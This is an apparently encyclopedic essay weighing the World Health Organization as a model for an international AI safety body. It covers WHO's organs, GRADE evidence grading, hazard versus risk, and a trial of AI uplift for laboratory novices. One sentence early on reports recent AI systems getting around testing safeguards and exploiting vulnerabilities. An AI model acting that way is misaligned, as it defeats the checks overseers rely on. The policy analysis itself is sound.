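# The World Health Organization as a model for an international AI safety body

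## What the World Health Organization does, and the argument for an AI counterpart

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, is the United Nations agency for health. It assesses medical evidence, sets technical standards, collects reports of outbreaks, declares international emergencies and helps poorer countries run their health services. Since about 2023, a growing number of scholars, officials and companies have called for an international body for artificial intelligence (AI), and some cite WHO as a precedent. An AI body modeled on WHO would tell governments what researchers know about the risks, give them measurements they can compare, pass on warnings and recommend minimum safeguards.

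In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, cites recent AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had already backed a global body under American leadership with China as a member. There is much less agreement on how such a body should be designed than on whether to have one.

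### Origins, organs and functions of WHO

Governments first cooperated on disease because quarantine was costing them money. Cholera spread along trade routes, and every port held ships under its own rules. In 1851, twelve states sent diplomats and doctors to Paris to agree on common rules. The doctors disagreed about whether cholera passed from person to person, and Britain, which had the most shipping to lose, had a commercial interest in concluding that it did not. Neither that meeting nor several later ones produced a lasting agreement. The first convention to take effect dates from 1892, some years after Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium, and it dealt mainly with ships passing through the Suez Canal.

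A permanent office in Paris followed in 1907, and the League of Nations added its own health organisation after the First World War. In 1946 an international conference in New York adopted the constitution of a single body to take over this work, and it entered into force on 7 April 1948.

WHO's governing body is the World Health Assembly, which meets once a year, usually in Geneva. Each of the more than 190 member states has one vote, regardless of size. The Assembly sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General, who can serve up to two five-year terms. An Executive Board of 34 health specialists designated by member states prepares the Assembly's decisions. The Director-General runs the Secretariat, which has several thousand staff in Geneva, six regional offices and country offices around the world. On technical questions, the Secretariat relies heavily on outside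 experts, who sit on its committees as individuals rather than as government representatives.

WHO's constitution lists twenty-two functions, five of which matter for the comparison with AI. WHO assesses evidence, for instance when a panel reviews trials of malaria drugs and recommends which to use. It sets standards, such as the International Classification of Diseases, which gives each cause of death a code so that countries count a fatal stroke the same way. Under the binding International Health Regulations (IHR), it collects the reports that states must make about dangerous health events on their territory. Its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under those rules. WHO also helps poorer states directly by training staff, supporting laboratories and checking the quality of medicines that those states could not check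 themselves.

WHO cannot inspect a country without its government's consent. It had to negotiate terms with China before an international team could go to Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origin of Covid-19. It also has no power to fine a government that hides an outbreak. The closest thing to a sanction in its constitution is the Assembly's right to suspend a member's vote and services, which exists mainly for members who do not pay their dues. A "WHO for AI" would therefore work by information, expertise and persuasion. States would have some legal duties, but nobody would enforce them.

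### Frontier AI and three meanings of "baseline"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies and laboratories, called developers, train these models with very large amounts of computing power. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Developers don't write the model's abilities into it line by line, so they have to test for them afterwards. These structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do are called evaluations.

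One way to test whether a model might help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen is to ask it hard virology questions and score the answers. A more expensive way is to recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, set everyone the same laboratory task, and compare how many in each group complete it.

Proposals for an AI body often say that it should provide a "baseline", which can mean three things. The first is *shared evidence*, an agreed account of what researchers know and how certain they are. In the pathogen case, experts whom many governments trust would state whether current models improve a novice's chances greatly, slightly or by an amount nobody can yet estimate. The second is *common measurement*, tests and units that give comparable results whoever runs them. Laboratories in Singapore and London would use the same task, time limit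 and definition of a novice, and would get about the same figure for the same model. The third is *minimum requirements*, the safeguards that every developer or state must have, such as a rule that no model goes on sale until it reliably refuses to help with listed pathogens.

A body could provide any one of these without the others. It could standardise the novice trial and publish the scores while governments still disagreed about whether a ten-point rise is alarming. It could report that most experts are worried, based on studies whose methods differ too much for their results to be compared. It could require refusals as a precaution before anyone had measured the danger, just as ports held ships long before anyone knew what caused cholera.

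Distinguishing these meanings is useful because states may accept one and refuse another. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) puts a common testing framework, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and "baseline transparency requirements" into a single annex for governments to adopt. A government that wants comparable tests but no disclosure duty would have to reopen the whole annex. A co-chair at a United Nations session on AI governance asked only for measurement, treating the requirements as already written. She said the world has enough AI principles and needs "a common way to prove they're being implemented".

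### The argument, premise by premise

The case for an AI counterpart to WHO has a fairly simple structure:

1. Harms from frontier AI cross borders, so a state cannot protect itself by regulating alone.
2. Governments lack a common view of the evidence about those harms.
3. An international expert body can supply a view that even rival governments believe.
4. Shared evidence and minimum rules change what developers and states do.
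5. WHO shows that an organisation can do all this.

The claim that AI risks cross borders is the easiest to support. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that existing systems could already help to design dangerous chemicals and find weaknesses in software, and that people can use AI products far from where they were developed. A country's rules may therefore fail to manage the risk even within its own borders. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of essays and case studies, gives the standard example, in which someone in one country misuses a system developed in another and harms people in a third.

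Unlike dangerous viruses, which can emerge almost anywhere and which nobody decides to export, frontier AI models come from very few places. According to *UN's first global AI science panel warns* (2026), The Next Web's coverage of the preliminary report by the UN's new scientific panel on AI, two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems. Those two governments could therefore do a great deal for everybody's safety by acting at home. The premise applies most strongly to the other 190 or so countries, which bear the risk and have little authority over the developers. But it does not hold for every harm. For example, a biased hiring program does its damage where an employer uses it, and national law can reach the employer.

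*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a shared understanding of what AI systems can do, and of their risks, as increasingly important as the systems evolve. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a programme with co-leads at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, finds that countries differ in how they assess, classify and grade AI risks. Some of the disagreement is about priorities, though, and no amount of evidence would resolve it. A minister can accept every finding about pathogens and still want computing power and trained engineers more urgently. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building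 first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Most of WHO's members get tangible benefits from it, including laboratories, training and medicines. An AI safety body that offered poorer states only reports on the dangers of models they do not build would give them a weak reason to join.

The argument depends most on the premise that rivals would believe the same experts. WHO's best evidence for this is the eradication of smallpox, which the Soviet Union proposed to the Assembly in 1958. From 1967 WHO ran an intensified campaign with large Soviet donations of vaccine, American money and an American director, and in 1980 the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. The two hostile superpowers relied on WHO's case counts throughout. Yet for part of that time the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox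 as a weapon, and WHO had no means of finding out. The rivals cooperated through WHO where they wanted the same thing, but this did not reveal what either was hiding.

The science of AI is also less ready. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), cites several doubts. Roberts observes that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that AI proposals most often copy for this purpose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that climate researchers have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, whereas researchers of digital technologies often cannot get the data. WHO's prehistory supports the sceptics. The delegates of 1851 had a forum, but nobody had yet identified the cholera bacterium, and meeting more often would not have changed that. A modern body could at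 least report how uncertain the experts are and why. This would be less useful than a consensus, but it would still help a government that hears only from lobbyists and enthusiasts.

Even if the evidence is good and widely believed, a WHO-like body cannot make developers and governments act on it. Civil aviation offers some encouragement. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang explains that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets states depart from its standards if they notify it of the difference. Adoption became nearly universal, which Huang attributes to states being able to see which of their peers deviated. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the United States and the European Union can restrict or ban airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. Making deviations visible works better when someone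 can respond to them. The record is poorer where nobody could. Over thirty thousand people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Huang notes that it produced debate and no regulation. Ho and colleagues give another reason to expect resistance: governments already hear arguments that regulating AI would harm national competitiveness, and those arguments may get stronger as the technology improves.

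### What the comparison has to establish

The last premise, that WHO shows such a body can work, makes this an argument from analogy, in which an AI body is expected to succeed because it would resemble WHO in other respects. The strength of the argument depends on whether the resemblance includes whatever produced WHO's results. Having an assembly, a secretariat and concerned members in common does not strengthen it. A defender of the analogy has to show that WHO itself improved health, since better vaccines or rising incomes might have done so anyway, and that the conditions WHO relied on also hold for AI.

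WHO's success in hearing about outbreaks owes a lot to independent observers. A government that conceals an epidemic can be exposed by its own doctors, by journalists, or by hospitals across the border that start to admit patients with the same disease. No one owns a virus, and any competent laboratory with a sample can examine it. But when a developer discovers in internal testing that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer may be the only one who knows. An AI body would need a substitute for those observers before it could match WHO's success with outbreaks. WHO's success in classifying causes of death depends much less on them and may carry over better to AI.

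This strict standard applies only to someone who wants to copy the institution. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Hatz argues that much of this literature uses the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. Researchers use concepts from nuclear history to describe a race between states, and they learn from arrangements that failed. They can also discuss radical proposals more readily, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international authority. Critics regularly object that the technologies are too different, since AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that only the direct transfer of a policy requires close similarity, and that researchers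 still learn something if they find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The same holds for WHO. Someone who cites it to show that near-universal technical agencies are possible needs to establish very little, but a great deal more is needed to justify having states report AI incidents under rules modelled on the International Health Regulations (IHR). AI incidents here are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.

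### Who cites WHO, and for which function

Proposals that cite WHO use it in different ways. Huang mentions it in a single sentence, arguing that the world created WHO for health and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear safety, and now needs an organisation for AI that can harmonise safety standards, run incident reporting, coordinate enforcement and transfer technology to developing countries. WHO sets standards, collects reports and gives poorer countries technical help, but it does not enforce compliance. Huang does not use WHO in the design itself, which takes its treaty and compliance system from the IAEA, expert standard-setting from ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union, the place for civil society from the International Labour Organization, and joint projects from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The essay is a blueprint for the World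 AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported the organisation's creation a week before the essay appeared.

The World Internet Conference report surveys nuclear safety, climate, trade, health, aviation and shipping, and takes one lesson from each. The lesson from WHO is how to handle sudden danger, through standard ways to notify others of an outbreak, early warning, and a rapid response that several countries coordinate. The report is somewhat generous in crediting WHO with a framework that covers source tracing, emergency quarantine and the allocation of resources. In practice, states impose quarantines and decide whether to let investigators in. The report also argues that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because AI systems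 are generative, autonomous and able to spread across domains.

The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) includes a more modest version among its four options. National governments would do most of the data collection and analysis. The UN would give them a common monitoring framework, collate their reports and ask follow-up questions, as WHO does when it monitors epidemic risks. This would cost the UN little, but the global picture could be no better than the national reports, and few governments can currently evaluate a frontier model themselves.

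*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) makes a broad appeal to precedent, citing infectious diseases and nuclear weapons as global risks that the world has governed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü formerly headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. The precedent supports the claim that states can govern a global risk, but it does not favour a body like WHO over an inspectorate like the one Üzümcü ran.

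*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) makes the proposal closest to WHO in substance, though it does not mention WHO. Its International Artificial Intelligence Agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who were both involved in the work of the UN's advisory body on AI, would start with a coalition of willing states rather than wait for a universal treaty. Chesterman had proposed an agency of the same name some years earlier. According to Maas and Villalobos, that version drew on the IAEA, took a graduated approach to enforcement and set its main red line at autonomous weapons and uncontrollable systems.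 The functions in the 2026 proposal have shifted considerably from those of a nuclear inspectorate towards those of WHO.

Proposals for AI institutions nonetheless rarely use WHO as a model. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and 35 existing bodies that authors commonly cite as examples. They found that proposals for an enforcement agency, often an "IAEA for AI", were particularly widespread, and that proposals for scientific assessment usually cited the IPCC. Their separate list of promising examples that nobody had yet invoked for AI includes WHO's emergency declaration and the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards that WHO runs jointly with the UN's food agency. Ho and colleagues compare their four proposed institutions to the IPCC, ICAO, the IAEA, CERN and several others. Their health examples are Gavi and the Global Fund, which pay for vaccines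 and medicines. Hatz judges that nuclear models appear dominant, above all in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. Hatz selected the 43 works in that review because they use the nuclear comparison, so they cannot show its dominance by themselves, and the judgement rests partly on other surveys.

Writers compare AI *risk* with disease far more often than they compare AI *institutions* with WHO. In *Elders urge global co-operation*, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior officials, cited a well-known statement that ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Maas and Villalobos record that the group then requested an agency modelled on the IAEA. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Director-General of WHO, signed a later Elders declaration, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. It calls for a global dialogue based on scientific research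 and for an essential role for the United Nations, but does not propose WHO as a model.

The most likely reason is that the early proposals grew out of fears about weapons and races between great powers, which made inspectors a priority. WHO has no inspectors, but that counts against it as a model only if the AI body is meant to inspect. For sharing evidence or developing common tests, it may be an advantage, since states give up less by joining.

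### Copying functions, and the case against one agency

In the foreword to Microsoft's volume, two of the company's executives, Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton, write that the focus should be less on which institution offers the best analogy and more on which functions AI needs. They name four: monitoring and managing globally significant risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. The list fits WHO rather well, though the volume has no chapter on it. The chapters cover ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and the bodies that oversee international finance.

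Part of the reasoning is historical. States created ICAO as the Second World War was ending, when formal treaties were easier to conclude, whereas today many formal and informal organisations have overlapping and competing roles. WHO dates from the same years. Maas and Villalobos similarly warn that proposals based on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed, and that states now tend to extend existing bodies before founding new ones. Microsoft has a stake in the question, since a company that sells AI may well prefer a loose set of initiatives to a single strong agency. Its advice is still sound as a method, because it allows someone to accept WHO's way of classifying diseases as a model while rejecting its way of collecting reports.

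WHO's functions may depend on one another. A poor country has more reason to report an outbreak to WHO if the same organisation may then send epidemiologists and supplies. Without that help, countries may stop reporting, even if the reporting rules stay the same. Ho and colleagues allow for this by grouping the eight functions they list into four institutions, according to which functions work well together. Anyone who proposes copying a single WHO function should check which others it depends on.

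In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil opposes any single, broad AI agency. He argues that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and the lack of computing power in poor countries are problems of arms control, human rights and development, and need different institutions. Researchers also disagree about the long-term risks, so an agency would struggle to decide which to address. Its members would be divided too. In late 2023, India, Russia and three other countries voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and eight more abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. The resolution was non-binding and did little more than stress the need to address the problem. Nabil would have existing UN agencies start AI initiatives within their own fields instead.

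WHO is a partial counterexample to the first of these points. It deals with plague, tobacco, childbirth and the purity of medicines, which have little in common as policy problems, and it has lasted for more than seventy-five years. It holds together because all its work concerns human health and because health professionals learn much the same science everywhere. AI, by contrast, is a technology used in every subject, and its researchers still disagree about basic questions of risk. Nabil's objection is therefore strong against an agency for everything that AI touches, but much weaker against a body that handles only frontier models and a short list of severe harms, such as help with pathogens. The relevant experts in that narrower field are fewer and already share many methods.

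His alternative is also closer to WHO than his title suggests. He wants the UN to develop voluntary frameworks, serve as an information hub for developing countries and give them impartial analysis of AI risks. WHO does much the same when it issues a treatment guideline to a health ministry that cannot review the trials itself. Nabil's dispute with Chesterman and Hall is more about whether frontier AI needs a new organisation to supply evidence, and whether that organisation should also set the tests and the rules, than about whether an international body should supply evidence at all.

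## How WHO grades evidence and separates hazard from risk

A health ministry that adopts a WHO treatment guideline relies on experts it did not choose and trials it has not read. To do so sensibly, it needs to know how the experts reached their advice and how sure they are. An AI body that offered shared evidence would also need a procedure for showing this. WHO developed its own fairly late, after public criticism, and still applies it unevenly.

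### From question to recommendation

A guideline starts in one of WHO's technical departments, such as the one for malaria. Following WHO's handbook for guideline development, the department first settles the scope, recruits a panel (the guideline development group) and writes the questions. Each question names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, a panel might ask whether injected artesunate prevents more deaths than quinine among African children with severe malaria. Fixing the outcome in advance stops the panel from picking whichever one looks best after it has seen the results.

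The plan then goes to the Guidelines Review Committee, made up of WHO staff and outside members. Under WHO's internal rules, the committee must approve the plan before work begins and the final text before publication, and it can send either back.

To manage conflicts of interest, the same rules require every outside expert to declare their interests, and WHO assesses the declaration before the expert contributes. WHO may then publish the interest and let the expert continue, keep the expert out of some discussions, or exclude them altogether. Companies may not pay for any of the work. If a company holds essential information, its staff may supply it to the panel but may not attend the meetings where the panel decides on recommendations. WHO must then give competing companies an equal chance to contribute.

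Once the committee has approved the plan, a separate team carries out a systematic review. It searches for every study that meets criteria set in advance, checks the quality of each one, and combines the results where it can. On the malaria question, the largest study was a 2010 trial in which doctors in nine African countries treated 5,425 children. Of those given artesunate, 8.5% died, compared with 10.9% of those given quinine.

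The reviewers then rate the whole body of evidence with GRADE, a method that many guideline organisations share. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *High* means that the reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. *Very low* means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different, according to the definitions in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*. As WHO describes the method, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

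- **Limitations in design or execution.** Perhaps the doctors knew which patients had the new drug and judged them more kindly.
- **Indirectness.** The trials studied adults, say, and the question is about children.
- **Imprecision.** There were so few patients that the drug could plausibly help or harm.
- **Inconsistency.** Good studies reached different answers and nobody can explain why.
- **Publication bias.** Researchers or companies have probably left unwelcome results in a drawer.

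Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would all make the effect look smaller than it probably is.

Finally, the panel decides what to recommend based on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. A strong recommendation means that nearly everyone who understood the evidence would make the same choice, while a conditional one means that most would but a sizeable minority might reasonably choose otherwise. In 2011, for example, WHO strongly recommended artesunate for children. Outside reviewers comment on the draft, the committee gives its final approval, and WHO publishes it. WHO now updates some guidelines continuously as new trials appear.

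The most useful feature of this method for AI is that it rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can admit that the evidence is poor and still tell governments to act, provided it explains why.

### The 2007 study and the reforms

WHO did not always work this way. For *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations*, published in The Lancet, Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007) interviewed directors or their delegates in 16 WHO departments between September 2003 and February 2004. Together, these departments published close to 180 reports containing recommendations each year. Almost all of them convened experts, but only a few had commissioned systematic reviews, and only one director reported grading the quality of the evidence. Asked about possible harms from following a recommendation, one director replied, "No harms are likely, since the recommendations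 were made by the top experts." Another complained that consensus meetings usually ended with the lowest common denominator or the views of whoever was most forceful.

Oxman and colleagues also read four guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. They chose clinical subjects because trials are most plentiful there, so WHO's use of evidence should have been strongest in these guidelines. Three of the four had no section on methods, and none linked individual recommendations to evidence.

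The interviews are more damaging, because none of the directors reported using the internal "guidelines for WHO guidelines" that WHO adopted in 2003. Only two planned to use them, and WHO had set up no way to check whether they did. The four guidelines dated from 1997 to 2003, so their writers had little or no chance to follow the new rules. Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, said the findings undermined "the very purpose of WHO" (Imaging Technology News, 2007).

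WHO set up the Guidelines Review Committee and adopted GRADE in the same year. According to WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* page, the committee exists to ensure that guidelines are based on the best available evidence and follow accepted international practice. Its power to refuse publication was probably the important change, because WHO already had decent written standards in 2003 and its departments ignored them as long as they could publish anyway.

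The committee still approved many strong recommendations based on weak evidence. In a 2014 paper, Alexander and colleagues counted 456 recommendations in 43 guidelines that the committee had approved between 2007 and 2012. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of the strong ones (55%) rested on evidence that the panels themselves had rated low or very low. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that panels should generally avoid making strong recommendations on such evidence, because a panel that is unsure how large the benefits and harms are can hardly be confident that one outweighs the other.

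According to *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis*, GRADE has exceptions that let a panel issue a strong recommendation on weak evidence, such as when there is a serious threat to health, or when two options may work equally well but one is clearly cheaper or less risky. In 2016, Alexander and colleagues checked whether WHO's 160 strong recommendations on weak evidence met such exceptions. They judged that 25 did. In another 33, the panel had underrated its evidence, and 29 were good practice statements that needed no grading. The remaining 73, nearly half, should have been conditional.

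Other organisations also make strong recommendations on weak evidence. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes how a consortium writing guidance on meningococcal disease did so with evidence of very low quality. WHO now devotes a chapter of its handbook to the problem. One motive appears in the 2007 interviews, where a director told Oxman and colleagues that experts had discussed harms only implicitly because stressing them might make the recommendations less useful to countries arguing for disease-control programmes. An AI panel would face the same pressure, because a conditional recommendation is of little use to a minister who wants a safety law passed.

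### Hazard, risk and diet soda

A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe that harm is under actual exposure. WHO assesses the two separately. In July 2023, for example, it published a hazard assessment and a risk assessment of the sweetener aspartame on the same day.

According to WHO's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), its cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B, the third highest of four levels). IARC based this on limited evidence linking aspartame to a type of liver cancer in people and limited evidence from animals. The joint expert committee on food additives of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

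An adult who weighs 70 kg can therefore consume 40 × 70 = 2,800 mg a day. That is a little over 9 cans of diet soda if each contains 300 mg, or 14 cans if each contains 200 mg. A child who weighs 35 kg reaches the limit at half as many cans. These figures assume that the person gets no aspartame from other food.

The two results are compatible because IARC and the additives committee assess different things. IARC assesses how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer at some dose. It puts processed meat in its top group alongside tobacco because it is confident that both cause cancer, even though smoking kills far more people. The additives committee assesses the risk at the amounts people consume. It first set the aspartame limit in 1981 by taking the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in rats and dividing it by a hundred as a safety margin.

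A shopper who hears only that a drink is "possibly carcinogenic" learns very little about whether to avoid it. Similarly, a minister who hears that a new AI model "can help make a pathogen" has learned only about a hazard. To judge the risk, the minister also needs to know who can use the model, what else they would need, and what would stop them.

### The dispute over airborne Covid-19

Careful grading can also delay a warning. In late March 2020, WHO posted on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and emphasised distance and hand-washing. If infected people also gave off fine particles that hung in the air, ventilation and better masks mattered a great deal, and keeping two metres apart indoors did not guarantee safety.

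There were already signs of airborne spread. At a choir rehearsal in Washington state on 10 March 2020, one singer with symptoms appears to have infected 52 of the other 60 people present. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO replied within days that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but that the question needed more research. It acknowledged spread through inhaled particles more clearly in spring 2021, but its public advice did not use the word "airborne" until December 2021.

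WHO's advisers had reasons for caution. Many came from hospital infection control, where classifying a disease as "airborne" means using special masks and isolation rooms. Masks were scarce, and trials had not clearly shown that the special ones protected staff better than surgical masks. Critics replied that WHO was demanding proof of airborne spread that it had never required for droplet spread, and that the dominance of droplets was largely an inherited assumption.

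I think the critics had the stronger argument, and GRADE supports them. Opening a window has few downsides and the threat to health was serious, which is close to the standard case for a strong recommendation on weak evidence. WHO also had a quicker route, because the Director-General's temporary recommendations under the IHR do not go through the guideline procedure.

WHO's later explanations differ somewhat. Soumya Swaminathan, then its chief scientist, told the journal Science in 2022 that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. In a 2024 report on terminology, written after long consultation with other health agencies and outside experts, WHO put more weight on the confusion caused by disciplines using the same words differently. It replaced the old division by droplet size with one term, "infectious respiratory particles", which covers particles of any size. Clearer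 terms would certainly have helped, but the advisers also treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait. An AI panel could easily make the same mistake about a danger that nobody has yet seen.

### Grading an AI risk claim

The claim that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus is a good test of the method because researchers have run a randomized trial. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts, is one source of this concern. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off.

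The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used a harmless virus for tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they had goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing the virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

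Applying GRADE to the question of whether AI access helps novices complete the core tasks gives roughly this:

| Factor | Evidence from the trial | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations in design | An independent statistician assigned the groups, and assessors did not know who had used AI. Participants did know. About as many people dropped out or missed too many sessions with AI (13) as without (12). | None |
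| Inconsistency | Nobody has run another trial of similar size to compare. | Hard to judge |
| Imprecision | Only nine people completed the core tasks. | Down two levels |
| Publication bias | The team registered its plan in advance, but developers also run trials and need not publish them. | Possible, not measurable |
| Indirectness | The models are old, and the outcome is laboratory work rather than an outbreak. | None for the 2025 models and these tasks; down for anything wider |

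The estimate is very imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

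So the certainty is low, even for the models in the trial. But a panel could be more confident that these models did not multiply novices' chances of success by five, because a fivefold increase lies well outside both ranges. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results, and the median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

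Computer-based tests gave the opposite result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on hard biology questions and on written and coding tasks. Under GRADE, these results are indirect evidence about laboratory work, not a contradiction, because knowing the answer and keeping cells alive for a month are different skills.

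### Where the method fits badly

GRADE assumes that the thing under test stays the same. Artesunate is the same molecule now as in 2010, so each new trial adds to the evidence from earlier ones. AI models, however, keep changing. One of the AI trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), noted that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial.

How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better models might change little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. The paper found that only 29 had gone into their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, which is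 a success rate of 41% at the hands-on stage, compared with the 21% implied by the earlier count. Bad advice from the models was a larger part of the problem than it had seemed, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

A reviewer asked about today's models would therefore lower the rating again, to very low, for indirectness. That rating is correct but could mislead. Someone who takes the trial as showing no effect could find "very low certainty" reassuring, even though the known source of error mostly makes the trial understate the risk. GRADE lets reviewers consider the direction of bias when they raise the rating of observational studies. An AI version should require them to state it for trials too, and should attach a model and a date to every rating.

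The outcome is also a poor fit. Doctors can count deaths from malaria, but nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help, and a panel can't wait for enough cases to analyze statistically. It has to infer the risk of an outbreak from results on laboratory tasks, and the trial did not study the steps in between. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants never had to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing.

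This is where hazard and risk come apart. A capability test measures hazard. A simple estimate of the extra risk from novices in a given year would be

*extra expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × q × H*

where *N* is the number of people who try, *p₀* and *p₁* are their chances of laboratory success without and with the model, *q* is the chance that success leads to an outbreak, and *H* is the average harm if it does. The trial informs only *p₁ − p₀*. Suppose that 50 people try and the model raises their chances from 5% to 25%. That gives 10 extra successes. If the developer's safeguards stop nine in ten of them from getting any help, it gives one. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the risk differs tenfold, much as it does between one can of soda and ten.

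Estimates of the other terms rest mostly on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. After respondents saw the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. Their median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Respondents therefore expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to roughly double the risk, which makes sense if many outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who already have training.

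This brings back the expert opinion that WHO spent years trying to rely on less, although forecasts about the trial could at least be checked. Virologists, who knew most about the work, had the least accurate median forecasts, at 30% success without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, had medians of 8% and 16%. With only 17 virologists, the difference might be due to chance, but it is a good reason for an AI panel to record its members' predictions before each trial and publish how accurate they were.

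## Existing scientific panels on AI risk

Two international groups of experts already assess AI risks for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in 2023. The other is a United Nations panel of forty experts that first met in March 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Unlike WHO, neither group has a mandate to recommend action, and both work mainly from research that others have published.

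### The International AI Safety Report

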